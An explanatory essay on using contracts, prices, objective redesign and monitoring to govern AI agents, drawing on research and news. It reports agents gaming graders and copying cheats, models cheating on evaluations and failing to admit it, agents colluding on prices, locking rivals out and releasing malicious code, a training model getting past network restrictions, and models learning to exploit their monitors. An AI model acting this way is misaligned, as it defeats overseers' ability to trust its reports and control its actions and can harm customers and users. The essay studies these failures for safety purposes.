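With many parties, bargaining can fail even if nothing hinders negotiation and nobody makes a mistake. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose automation harms other firms through the product market. All of them would gain from an agreement to automate less, but each would gain still more by staying out while the others kept to it, so such an agreement needs a way to bind everyone.

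To hold an agent to a contract, the other side has to know which agent signed it and be able to find that agent again. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each agent a lasting digital identity with cryptographic keys, so that it can sign agreements. Marketplaces could issue credentials that record an agent's completed transactions, and regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules. Without these measures, a dishonest agent could return under a new name. One person could also create many fake agents to claim a larger share of a common resource, so some markets might require proof that each account belongs to a different human.

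Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user's agent the same starting budget in a virtual currency. A poor user's agent could then bid as much as a rich user's, which would partly answer Danzon's worry about letting ability to pay decide who gets what. But a more capable agent could still get more out of the same budget.

Most of these institutions don't exist yet. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

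When agents do reach an agreement, it may harm others. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents competed as sellers with the same wholesale costs. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. The sellers stopped reducing each other's profits, but their customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

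The same thing can happen in the auction for computing time. If B agrees to stay out, A pays 4 instead of 7, and the two can split the saving of 3, which the cluster owner loses. Payment rules and contracts deal with harm among the parties they cover, so harm to anyone else still calls for a tax, liability or regulation.

### Experiments with learning agents

Researchers first tested many of these ideas on small programs that learn by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let such agents sign contracts that transferred reward between them. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The contract transfers 1.5 units of reward from a defector to the other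 player.

| Choices | Rewards without the contract | Rewards with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
| One defects | 0 for the defector, −3 for the other | −1.5 each |
| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

With the contract, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Both players have a reason to sign, because each expects −2 without it and −1 with it.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which every agent can see the full situation. If one agent can propose any contract and every other agent can veto it, self-interested play leads to the highest total reward. However, the proposer keeps the whole gain, leaving the others no better or worse off than without a contract. The result may not hold if two or more agents can make proposals.

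The experiments tested contracts in five games with groups of two, four and eight agents. In one game, Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only when a nearby river is clean enough, and cleaning it earns nothing. The contract made the other agents pay an agent up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it removed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at all three group sizes. Standard training worked less well in the larger versions of Cleanup, where agents had trouble learning how to respond to each contract. In the complex games, a method that first trained agents under randomly chosen contracts did at least as well as training them all to maximise their joint reward. The exception was a two-agent game with so much food that the agents had little conflict.

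*LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses taxes instead. A central program, the "tax planner", observes the whole game and every agent's actions, then sets a tax rate and an allowance for each agent. It learns the rates that produce the highest total reward, with a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance.

In the two-player "escape room" game, one player earns 10 points for opening a door, but only if the other player loses 1 point by pulling a lever. The best total is 9. Agents trained without transfers failed completely because neither had an incentive to pull the lever. With the planner, the agents reached the best total in a single step. In a round of Cleanup with five agents, the planner heavily taxed two full-time apple pickers and gave a large allowance to a full-time cleaner, while the other two agents split their time between the two jobs.

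In both sets of experiments, the transfers changed the agents' rewards directly, so pass-through was complete. An agent could not break a contract, because the contract was part of what it optimised. But a payment between two real companies might never affect their agents' objectives. The researchers also measured success by the total points the agents were trying to earn, so they did not test what happens when those points are a poor proxy.

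### Contracts between language models

A language model is usually given a contract as text in its prompt, after it has been trained. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. They told each model to maximise its own points and compared several ways of supporting cooperation. In the table, 0% is the result when everyone defects and 100% the result when everyone cooperates.

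| Arrangement | How it works | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | agents play once | 7% |
| Reputation | partners change, but agents can see past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repetition | the same agents play many rounds | 59% |
| Mediation | agents can let a program with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
| Contract | agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

The agents wrote the contracts themselves and voted on which one to use. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Without any arrangement, the average fell from 7% to 2%. With contracts, it rose to nearly 100%, so competition between models made contracts more effective. The result is encouraging, but the games were simple and the program enforced every contract perfectly.

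Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, found that enforcement matters a great deal in a two-player board game. Each player needs coloured chips to cross the board and often has to get some from the other. Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep their promises. Six language models, each playing against a copy of itself, broke an average of 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

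When a program carried out contracts automatically, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both finished in 61% of games without a contract and in 79% of games with an automatic one.

When a second language model had to interpret the players' negotiation at each turn, both players finished in only 46% of these games. The contracts covered about as many squares as the automatic ones, but usually fell slightly short of what the players needed. Players often cited their contract when refusing the extra trades they still needed, so a vague contract can be worse than no contract. Most of these figures come from one game per board and model, so the differences between individual models are less certain than the averages.

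### Many agents with one owner

Suppose agents A, B and C all belong to the same company. When A pays 7 for the computing hour, the money moves between the company's accounts. A fine for delaying B's work would do the same. Neither payment changes the company's total cost by itself, and each changes A's behaviour only if it affects something that A optimises or needs.

Companies have good reason to avoid many internal payments. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) cites Coase's 1937 argument that firms arise because using markets is costly. A manager can simply give the hour to the most valuable job. With thousands of agents, though, the manager may not know which job that is, and an internal price could help identify it.

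Computing credits are one substitute for money. If A has 20 credits for the day and spends 7 on this hour, it has 13 left for its other jobs. This makes A bid more carefully only if its objective includes those jobs and it plans ahead.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a more elaborate system in which agents bid for each step of a shared task. The winner pays to do the step, then receives what the next winner pays to continue. An agent can earn more by making the next step easier, so credit for a good result passes back along the chain. The system builds on a 2020 proof by Chang and colleagues that the best overall plan is stable when agents maximise their profit on each transaction. For the price to equal the winner's full valuation, every agent must have an exact copy bidding against it. The chain's value also depends on how the owner scores the finished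 work, so a faulty score would distort the price of every earlier step.

An internal price would help where agents waste a shared resource. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Some sent 30 requests a second, and in one run the agents made 2.4 million requests while the system accepted only 117 jobs. A small charge in credits for each request would have given them a reason to wait.

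In another of Anthropic's experiments, payments could not have settled the underlying conflict, because the owner had given the agents incompatible instructions. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first about the others. They assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and some locked rivals out of their accounts or released self-replicating malicious code. The owner needed to choose a language, and an auction would only have picked the one whose agent bid the most.

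### Acceptance as payment, and cheating that spreads

Agents with no money or credits may still respond to whether a system accepts their work. Google DeepMind saw this when it set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematical problems. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), one agent found a flaw in the grading program. Every successful submission went into a library that all the agents could read, so the exploit spread. Some agents objected, but nobody was actively monitoring the channel for complaints. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems less than an hour and a half after the start.

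In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33% of agents in the first round of teamwork, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. The prospect of acceptance was enough to increase cheating, without any offer of money or change in training.

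Seeing a teammate cheat successfully had an even larger effect. 94% of agents cheated when their shared record showed that a cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Many agents copied a cheat even after it had been rejected or penalised. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat themselves. In another experiment, the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent had been penalised. This reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

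Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Acceptance of a cheat may act as permission, and agents often gave it as their reason for copying. But the record also contains a working method for passing a test that honest code can't pass. Penalizing the first cheater removes the permission but leaves the method where other agents can see it. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

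A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

These percentages come mostly from one OpenAI model, which Vaid used in 14 of the 17 experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates could be quite different in ordinary use.

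The habit also depended on how much of the earlier record an agent could still see. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. If agents have begun to copy a cheat, starting again with fresh agents and a clean record may work better than penalising the old ones.

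## Redesigning the objective

A company whose agent values useless jobs has to change what the agent optimises, or make it optimise less hard. Putting a price on computing time will not help, however high or low the price is.

### How a measure misdirects effort

Many jobs combine work that is easy to measure with work that isn't. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the best-known economic theory of such jobs in 1991. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recounts their example of teachers, who spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving when they are paid by test scores, so a fixed salary may work better. It also recounts an example from a related 1994 study by George Baker and his co-authors, in which a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to mislead customers about what their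 cars need.

Suppose a mechanic at the garage divides effort between repairs and honest diagnosis, and each unit of either is worth 1 to the business, so the goal is f = (1, 1). The garage measures only completed repairs. A unit of effort on repairs adds 3 points to this measure, while a unit on honest diagnosis subtracts 1, because some customers learn that they need no repair. The measure is therefore g = (3, −1). Effort of a₁ on repairs and a₂ on diagnosis costs the mechanic (a₁² + a₂²)/2. A negative a₂ means effort spent misleading customers.

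If the garage pays b per point, the mechanic adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns. That means 3b of repair work and −b of diagnosis. The joint gain to the garage and the mechanic is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, or 2b − 5b². (The bonus drops out because one pays it to the other.) The joint gain is largest at

b = f·g/|g|² = 2/10 = 0.2,

where f·g multiplies the matching entries of f and g and adds the results, and |g|² is the sum of the squared entries of g.

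| Measure g | Pay per point | Repair effort | Diagnosis effort | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| (3, −1) | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| (3, −1) | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| (3, 1) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the garage raises the pay rate from 0.2 to 1, the mechanic's score rises from 2 to 10 and the joint gain falls from 0.2 to −3. If the rate is above 0.4, the garage and the mechanic would together be better off with no bonus.

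Baker later measured distortion by the angle between f and g. At the best pay rate, the joint gain equals the squared cosine of that angle, here 20%, times the gain from a perfect measure. Awarding more points per repair would change the best pay rate but not the angle, so no pay rate can recover the other 80%.

The garage can therefore improve the measure, perhaps by having a second mechanic confirm each diagnosis. If a unit of honest diagnosis then added a point instead of subtracting one, the best joint gain would rise to 0.8, not counting the second mechanic's pay. The better measure would also justify doubling the pay rate. If the garage can't improve the measure, it should pay very little per point.

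Both remedies require some knowledge of f. If a garage could write f down in full, it would simply pay for f, but in practice it has to estimate f from occasional careful checks.

Another option is to sell the garage to the mechanic, who would then keep all the profit and bear the loss when customers stop trusting the business. This works only if the mechanic can afford the price and is willing to take the risk.

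### The same problem in AI training

In AI training, the reward function corresponds to g, and the amount of optimisation corresponds roughly to b. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race. They consider such errors in reward design "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", because designers can't foresee every situation and don't know how to turn some goals into a reward.

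They also apply the lesson about weak incentives to self-driving cars. Rewarding a car for arriving quickly is much easier than rewarding it for accommodating other drivers. Designers may need to weaken the reward for speed for the less reliable reward for cooperation to have much influence.

An incomplete measure can do more damage with a machine than with a person. If a company pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase appears in the way, the worker will walk around it. The contract doesn't mention vases, but a worker who broke it could be charged for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase.

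### Optimising an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early mathematical account of when an incomplete objective becomes disastrous. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only some of them. Because resources are scarce, the system can eventually improve the included attributes only at the expense of the others.

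Suppose an AI system divides staff time at a paper mill between production and maintenance, and its objective counts only production. Let x be the amount of time moved from maintenance to production, starting from the ideal split, and let the mill's true value be 2 − e⁻ˣ − eˣ. If the mill begins with too much maintenance, at x = −1, moving time to production raises its value from −1.1 to 0 at x = 0. After that, the value falls to −1.1 at x = 1, −5.5 at x = 2 and −18.1 at x = 3, while production keeps rising.

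Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any fixed, incomplete objective leads to unbounded losses under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause such losses. Real losses are usually limited. For example, a mill can't cut maintenance time below zero, but by the time it reaches zero, it may have ruined its machines.

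They also analyse two repairs. One is to forbid the system from changing any omitted attribute. Every gain on the objective is then a real gain, because nothing else gets worse. But someone has to identify those attributes well enough to protect them, and the rule can block useful trade-offs. At x = −1, it would stop the mill from moving surplus maintenance time into production.

The other repair is to update the objective as conditions change. If the system may destroy a great deal to gain very little, updating guarantees nothing, and the only safe choice is to switch the system off at once. If the system wastes no resources, the person can keep its objective focused on the attributes where a small improvement currently matters most. At x = −1, that means production. At x = 0, production and maintenance matter equally, so the person should stop the system. Progress is certain only if the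 system moves slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't resist the updates.

Combining the two repairs works better than using either alone. At each step, the person lets the system trade only the attribute that currently matters most against the one that matters least, and holds the rest fixed. In the model, this process reaches the best possible outcome. However, it assumes the person can always tell which attributes matter most, and the difficulty of doing so is much of what made the objective hard to write.

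### When heavy optimisation does little harm

Later work found milder cases. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example with bell curves, the goal has a variance of 1 and the discrepancy a variance of 0.5. If the two are independent, the goal rises by two thirds of a unit for each unit of the proxy. With the same variances, this gain increases to 0.78 if their covariance is −0.3, because high values of the goal then tend to come with low discrepancies. It falls to 0.62 if the covariance is +0.3, because the discrepancy then makes up more of a high proxy score.

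Earlier studies covered independent discrepancies that often take extreme values. In that case, if the goal itself rarely takes extreme values, it stops improving at some point but doesn't collapse.

The expected value of the goal collapses in their example where large discrepancies accompany low values of the goal. It shrinks in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹, where m is the lowest proxy score that the optimiser accepts and b is higher when extreme discrepancies are rarer. Doubling m cuts the expected value to a quarter if b is 3 and to a sixteenth if b is 5, so making extreme discrepancies rarer doesn't always make a proxy safer to optimise.

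*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws the stricter conclusion that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, because developers can't locate the point where optimisation turns harmful before reaching it. The paper argues that even a perfect objective wouldn't remove the problem, since limited data and computing power always leave some gap between the objective and the trained system's behaviour.

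They are probably right that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, since developers observe neither the full goal nor the discrepancy. This also makes it hard to set a limit, because a developer could stop long before the breaking point or well after it. Their claim that collapse is the likely default is less certain, because the mathematics includes both harmless and disastrous cases.

### Changing the training reward

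Experiments offer some guidance on reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks with faulty rewards. In the coding task, the model could overwrite the tests that graded its work. In the medical task, it could earn half the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the biography task, it could gain reward by inventing facts. They ran each version ten times.

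The simplest correction was to detect cheating and subtract a penalty from the reward. In the coding task, most runs still ended in reward hacking, because the model learned to exploit the detectors' consistent mistakes.

Wong and colleagues also simulated a detector that was right 90% of the time and erred at random. With this detector, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt, and it suppressed cheating better than the real detectors did. The penalty works like a charge included in V, and it needs to be large and reliable enough that honest work earns more reward than cheating.

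Easier problems also reduced cheating, with or without a detector, probably because honest attempts succeed more often and the model has less to gain by cheating. In some versions of the medical and biography tasks, better-designed detectors brought cheating down to its level before training. The coding results suggest that how well a penalty works depends on the quality of the measure that triggers it.

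### Changing the instructions instead

Another method leaves the faulty reward or training data alone and changes the instructions to request the behavior it encourages. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on programming solutions that passed one visible test by cheating. They added an instruction to each problem asking for such a solution, such as code that works on the given test and fails on everything else. They removed the instruction after training.

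The model that was told to cheat during training cheated less afterward than one trained on the same solutions without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, it also solved problems better than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. The idea is that the model learns to cheat when asked, rather than in general. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the effect didn't come merely from changing the prompt.

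The method also reduced flattery, abusive replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But it can be fragile. In the flattery experiment, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" at the start of one instruction made the method much less effective.

In these four experiments, the model learned by copying examples rather than from a reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning test on two other models. When an added instruction pointed to the loophole, both models cheated nearly 100% of the time in training. They almost never cheated once the instruction was removed. However, a model that cheats throughout training may get little practice at the real task.

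### Letting AI systems search for better training methods

The strongest evidence that training can reduce known failures comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to correct ten failures in small open models. The failures included reward hacking, deception, flattery and invented facts. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

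Chen and colleagues designed the agents' objective to be hard to satisfy by accident. For each failure, they combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root. If a method closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third, an ordinary average would give it 40%, but the geometric mean gives it zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

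On all ten failures, the top-ranked method improved the model's result on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise, as we would expect from the multitask theory when a measure is narrow.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

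Chen and colleagues also found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. This is the simplest form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for high scores also selects for luck.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% in an automated audit of all ten failures. The released model, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% score is impressive for so little data, though the audit covered only those ten failures.

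### What the fixes did not reach

A method can improve test scores without removing the bad behaviour in situations the tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and then misbehaved much more widely. They tried three proposed fixes and tested the models with ordinary questions and with questions that resembled the training material.

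One remedy was to mix good examples in with the bad. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt also asked for an answer formatted as code.

Another remedy was to train the model on good examples afterwards. After 10,000 of them, the rate was close to zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the code format. That is a large improvement, but a developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have thought the problem was gone.

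The third cure was the instruction method that Wichers and colleagues tested. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used it in training its production models. In one experiment, Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. When the model learned from its own answers, as it would in reinforcement learning, it behaved well under similar and even opposite instructions. But when it was given the exact training instruction again, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's answers.

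These experiments were small and deliberately artificial, and the fixes usually reduced bad behaviour even in the contexts that triggered it. The fixes are still worth using, but the results are a reason to test a fixed system in conditions that resemble its training.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Their agents had nothing to optimise where no test for a failure existed, which is likely for failures that are new or rare. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures may appear only during days of independent work, and a method that takes days to test allows far fewer attempts than one that takes 30 minutes.

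### Prices inside an organisation

An organisation can also redesign its managers' objectives by charging its own departments. An internal carbon fee, for example, charges each department for the carbon dioxide it emits. The fee resembles a Pigouvian tax, except that the organisation sets the rate and keeps the money. It works by changing the figures the organisation uses to judge its managers.

At the second paper mill, an internal charge of 4 per tonne for machine wear would correct the managers' measure. If the owners added another charge of 4 per tonne for the harm the waste does to the town, the managers would produce 4 tonnes, the best output for the mill and town together.

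Like a tax, an internal price lets each manager look for the cheapest way to cut the cost. It also shares a tax's weakness, because it has no effect if head office covers every department's overspending. The charge for wear is easier to set than the charge for harm to the town, because the mill can base it on repair bills. For the harm, the mill needs an outside estimate, and it has a financial reason to choose a low one.

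Adding a price or target for every side effect can create new conflicts. *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (van de Poll, 2026) argues that organisations respond to each problem by adding measures and controls, and rarely remove old ones. In its framework, a new approval step that improves safety by 3 and worsens speed by 1 has a total effect of 4 but a net benefit of only 2, so half of the effect is lost to internal conflict. The paper offers no data, and the calculation requires a common scale for safety and speed. Still, the argument is a good reason to replace a bad target with a better one instead of keeping both.

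### Why redesign alone leaves the externality

The mill's owners gain from the charge for wear, but adding the charge for waste reduces their profit by 4 a day. The reduction comes from lost sales, since the charges are internal payments that cost the mill nothing.

Even a perfect measure of the owners' interests would leave out the town's interests. Selling the garage to the mechanic has the same limit. The mechanic would then care about losing customers but would have no new reason to care about oil running into a neighbour's well.

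Some owners choose to include other people's costs in their objective. If a rival mill doesn't include them, it earns 4 more each day, which it can spend on new machines or lower prices. Over time, the mill that includes them may lose business to its rival, and the river may end up no cleaner.

#### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model simulated twenty audience members, who chose between pairs of messages. The two models then learned from the winning messages and, in one version, also from the audience's comments.

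El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained original and used a third model to look for misconduct. The table gives results for the version with comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in percentage points | Misconduct measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
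| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist language in the election messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the rates started low, so some large relative increases amount to less than one message in a hundred.

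Training did give the model a commercial advantage, at least in sales. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

The evidence on misconduct is more mixed. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of by short biographies. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

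The experiment supports the claim about rivals only indirectly. It shows that a model trained to win an audience beats an untrained one and often becomes less honest, but not that the dishonesty caused the win. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. A direct test would train one model to win and another to win without deceiving anyone, then have them compete.

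A bidding game in *Evolving Deception* (2026) also suggests that more deception doesn't always help. Explicit permission to deceive made agents lie more but not win more. One group of models won 80% of multi-round contests when the instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when they allowed it. But agents in the single-round version deceived most of the time even without permission, so these results don't compare deceptive bidders with honest ones.

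How much a seller loses by being honest probably depends on whether customers discover other sellers' lies. El and Zou point out that real people can check a claim against other information and punish a fabrication, which their simulated audience could not do. If buyers return faulty goods and warn their friends, dishonesty costs the seller money, and a better objective would include that cost. If buyers never discover the lie, or if the harm falls on someone else, the seller has no such reason to stop lying.

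A marketplace operator can change that calculation for every seller by setting a rule, whereas training one seller's agent to be honest changes only that agent. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) notes that earlier research on dishonest AI agents mostly diagnosed the behaviour or edited the model, and didn't change the incentives that the operator controls.

For the same reason, a tax on waste could protect the considerate mill. If every mill owed 4 per tonne and its managers counted the full charge, the considerate mill and its rival would each produce 4 tonnes and earn 16 after tax. The considerate mill would then need to drop its own fee for waste, or its managers would count the same harm twice and cut output to 2 tonnes.

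## Monitoring and internal controls

The second paper mill's owners could limit the damage without fixing the faulty bonus formula. If they knew that 6 tonnes a day was best for the mill, they could require their own approval for anything above that. The managers would still want to produce 8 tonnes, but the owners would stop them.

Controls like this are most useful when nobody can write down a good measure, because it is often easier to recognise bad conduct than to define good work in advance. The garage may never find a points system that measures honest diagnosis, but a supervisor who hears a mechanic recommend new brakes for a car with sound ones knows that something is wrong.

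Monitoring how a model behaves during a test also reveals problems that its score doesn't show. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, put five leading AI models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five cheated, which can make a model look more capable than it is. When AISI asked the models about it later, they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and AISI thinks cheating depends more on how developers train a model.

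### Detect, judge, stop, correct

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as examining a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell whether it is working as intended. Monitoring is useful only if it detects possible misconduct and someone then judges it, stops it and corrects the cause, and each of these steps can fail.

Monitoring can miss a problem if it covers too little or if the people being monitored know when it will happen. A factory owner who knows the date of an inspection can run the pollution filters just for that day. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that frontier AI models are also becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than AISI expected.

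Even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 90 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. When fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, reviewers may start dismissing them all.

Other AI systems can do some of the review, but they make mistakes too. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

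Someone needs the authority and the means to stop a model in time. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training got past the company's network restrictions and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI has also built a central control that can halt its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't need to build their own.

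If a switch can stop an agent within 35 seconds, most of the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. But even 35 seconds is too long if the agent can send a payment or delete a database in one second, so the company needs to require approval before such actions. The person who can stop a project may also have a deadline to meet, which gives them a reason to let a questionable run finish.

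Kerr's insurance company could recover every overpayment it found, but its clerks would keep making new ones until their incentives changed. A developer can try to correct an AI system by training it against a monitor's alerts, but this can teach the system to avoid the alerts instead of the misconduct, as happened when Wong and colleagues' coding model learned to exploit its detectors' mistakes. The developer therefore needs a separate check, kept out of training, to find out whether the behaviour has improved.

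### When does inspection deter misconduct?

For a person who weighs the consequences, inspection deters misconduct if

p × F > g,

where p is the probability of detection, F is the penalty and g is the gain from misconduct.

Suppose a maintenance worker at the mill can save an hour, worth $50 to him, by skipping a safety check and signing the log anyway. The owners reinspect one machine in five, and the inspector notices a skipped check half the time, so p, the chance of catching him, is 10%. A $400 penalty then has an expected cost of $40, so the worker skips the check. The owners could raise the penalty to $600, or keep it at $400 and reinspect three machines in ten. Either change raises the expected cost to $60, which is more than the hour is worth to him.

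Inspectors who blame honest workers weaken the deterrent. If a worker who does the check still has a probability q of being punished, the condition becomes

(p − q) × F > g.

With p at 10% and q at 4%, honest work reduces the expected penalty by only 6% of F. A $600 penalty no longer deters the worker, because doing the check saves him just $36 in expected penalties. The owners would need a penalty above $833.

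Penalties are also limited, since a worker can't lose much more than his job and savings. Higher pay gives him more to lose, but it deters misconduct only if someone might catch him. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

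### Why AI systems may not respond to penalties

An AI system has no salary to lose, and threatening to shut it down works only if training has made it respond to such threats. However, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward during training, and a version of the inspection condition then applies.

After training, developers often run a model without further learning, so punishing it doesn't change its later behaviour unless someone retrains it or tells it about the punishment. Even telling it may not be enough. Vaid found that agents copied cheats that had already been penalised. In AISI's tests, some models considered whether an action would count as cheating and then did it anyway.

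Monitoring can protect people by blocking harmful actions, whether or not the risk of being caught deters the agent. Suppose a monitor has a 90% chance of blocking each harmful attempt, independent of the others. An agent that tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one attempt past the monitor. If the first blocked attempt shuts the agent down, that chance falls to 10%, because the agent succeeds only if the monitor misses its first attempt.

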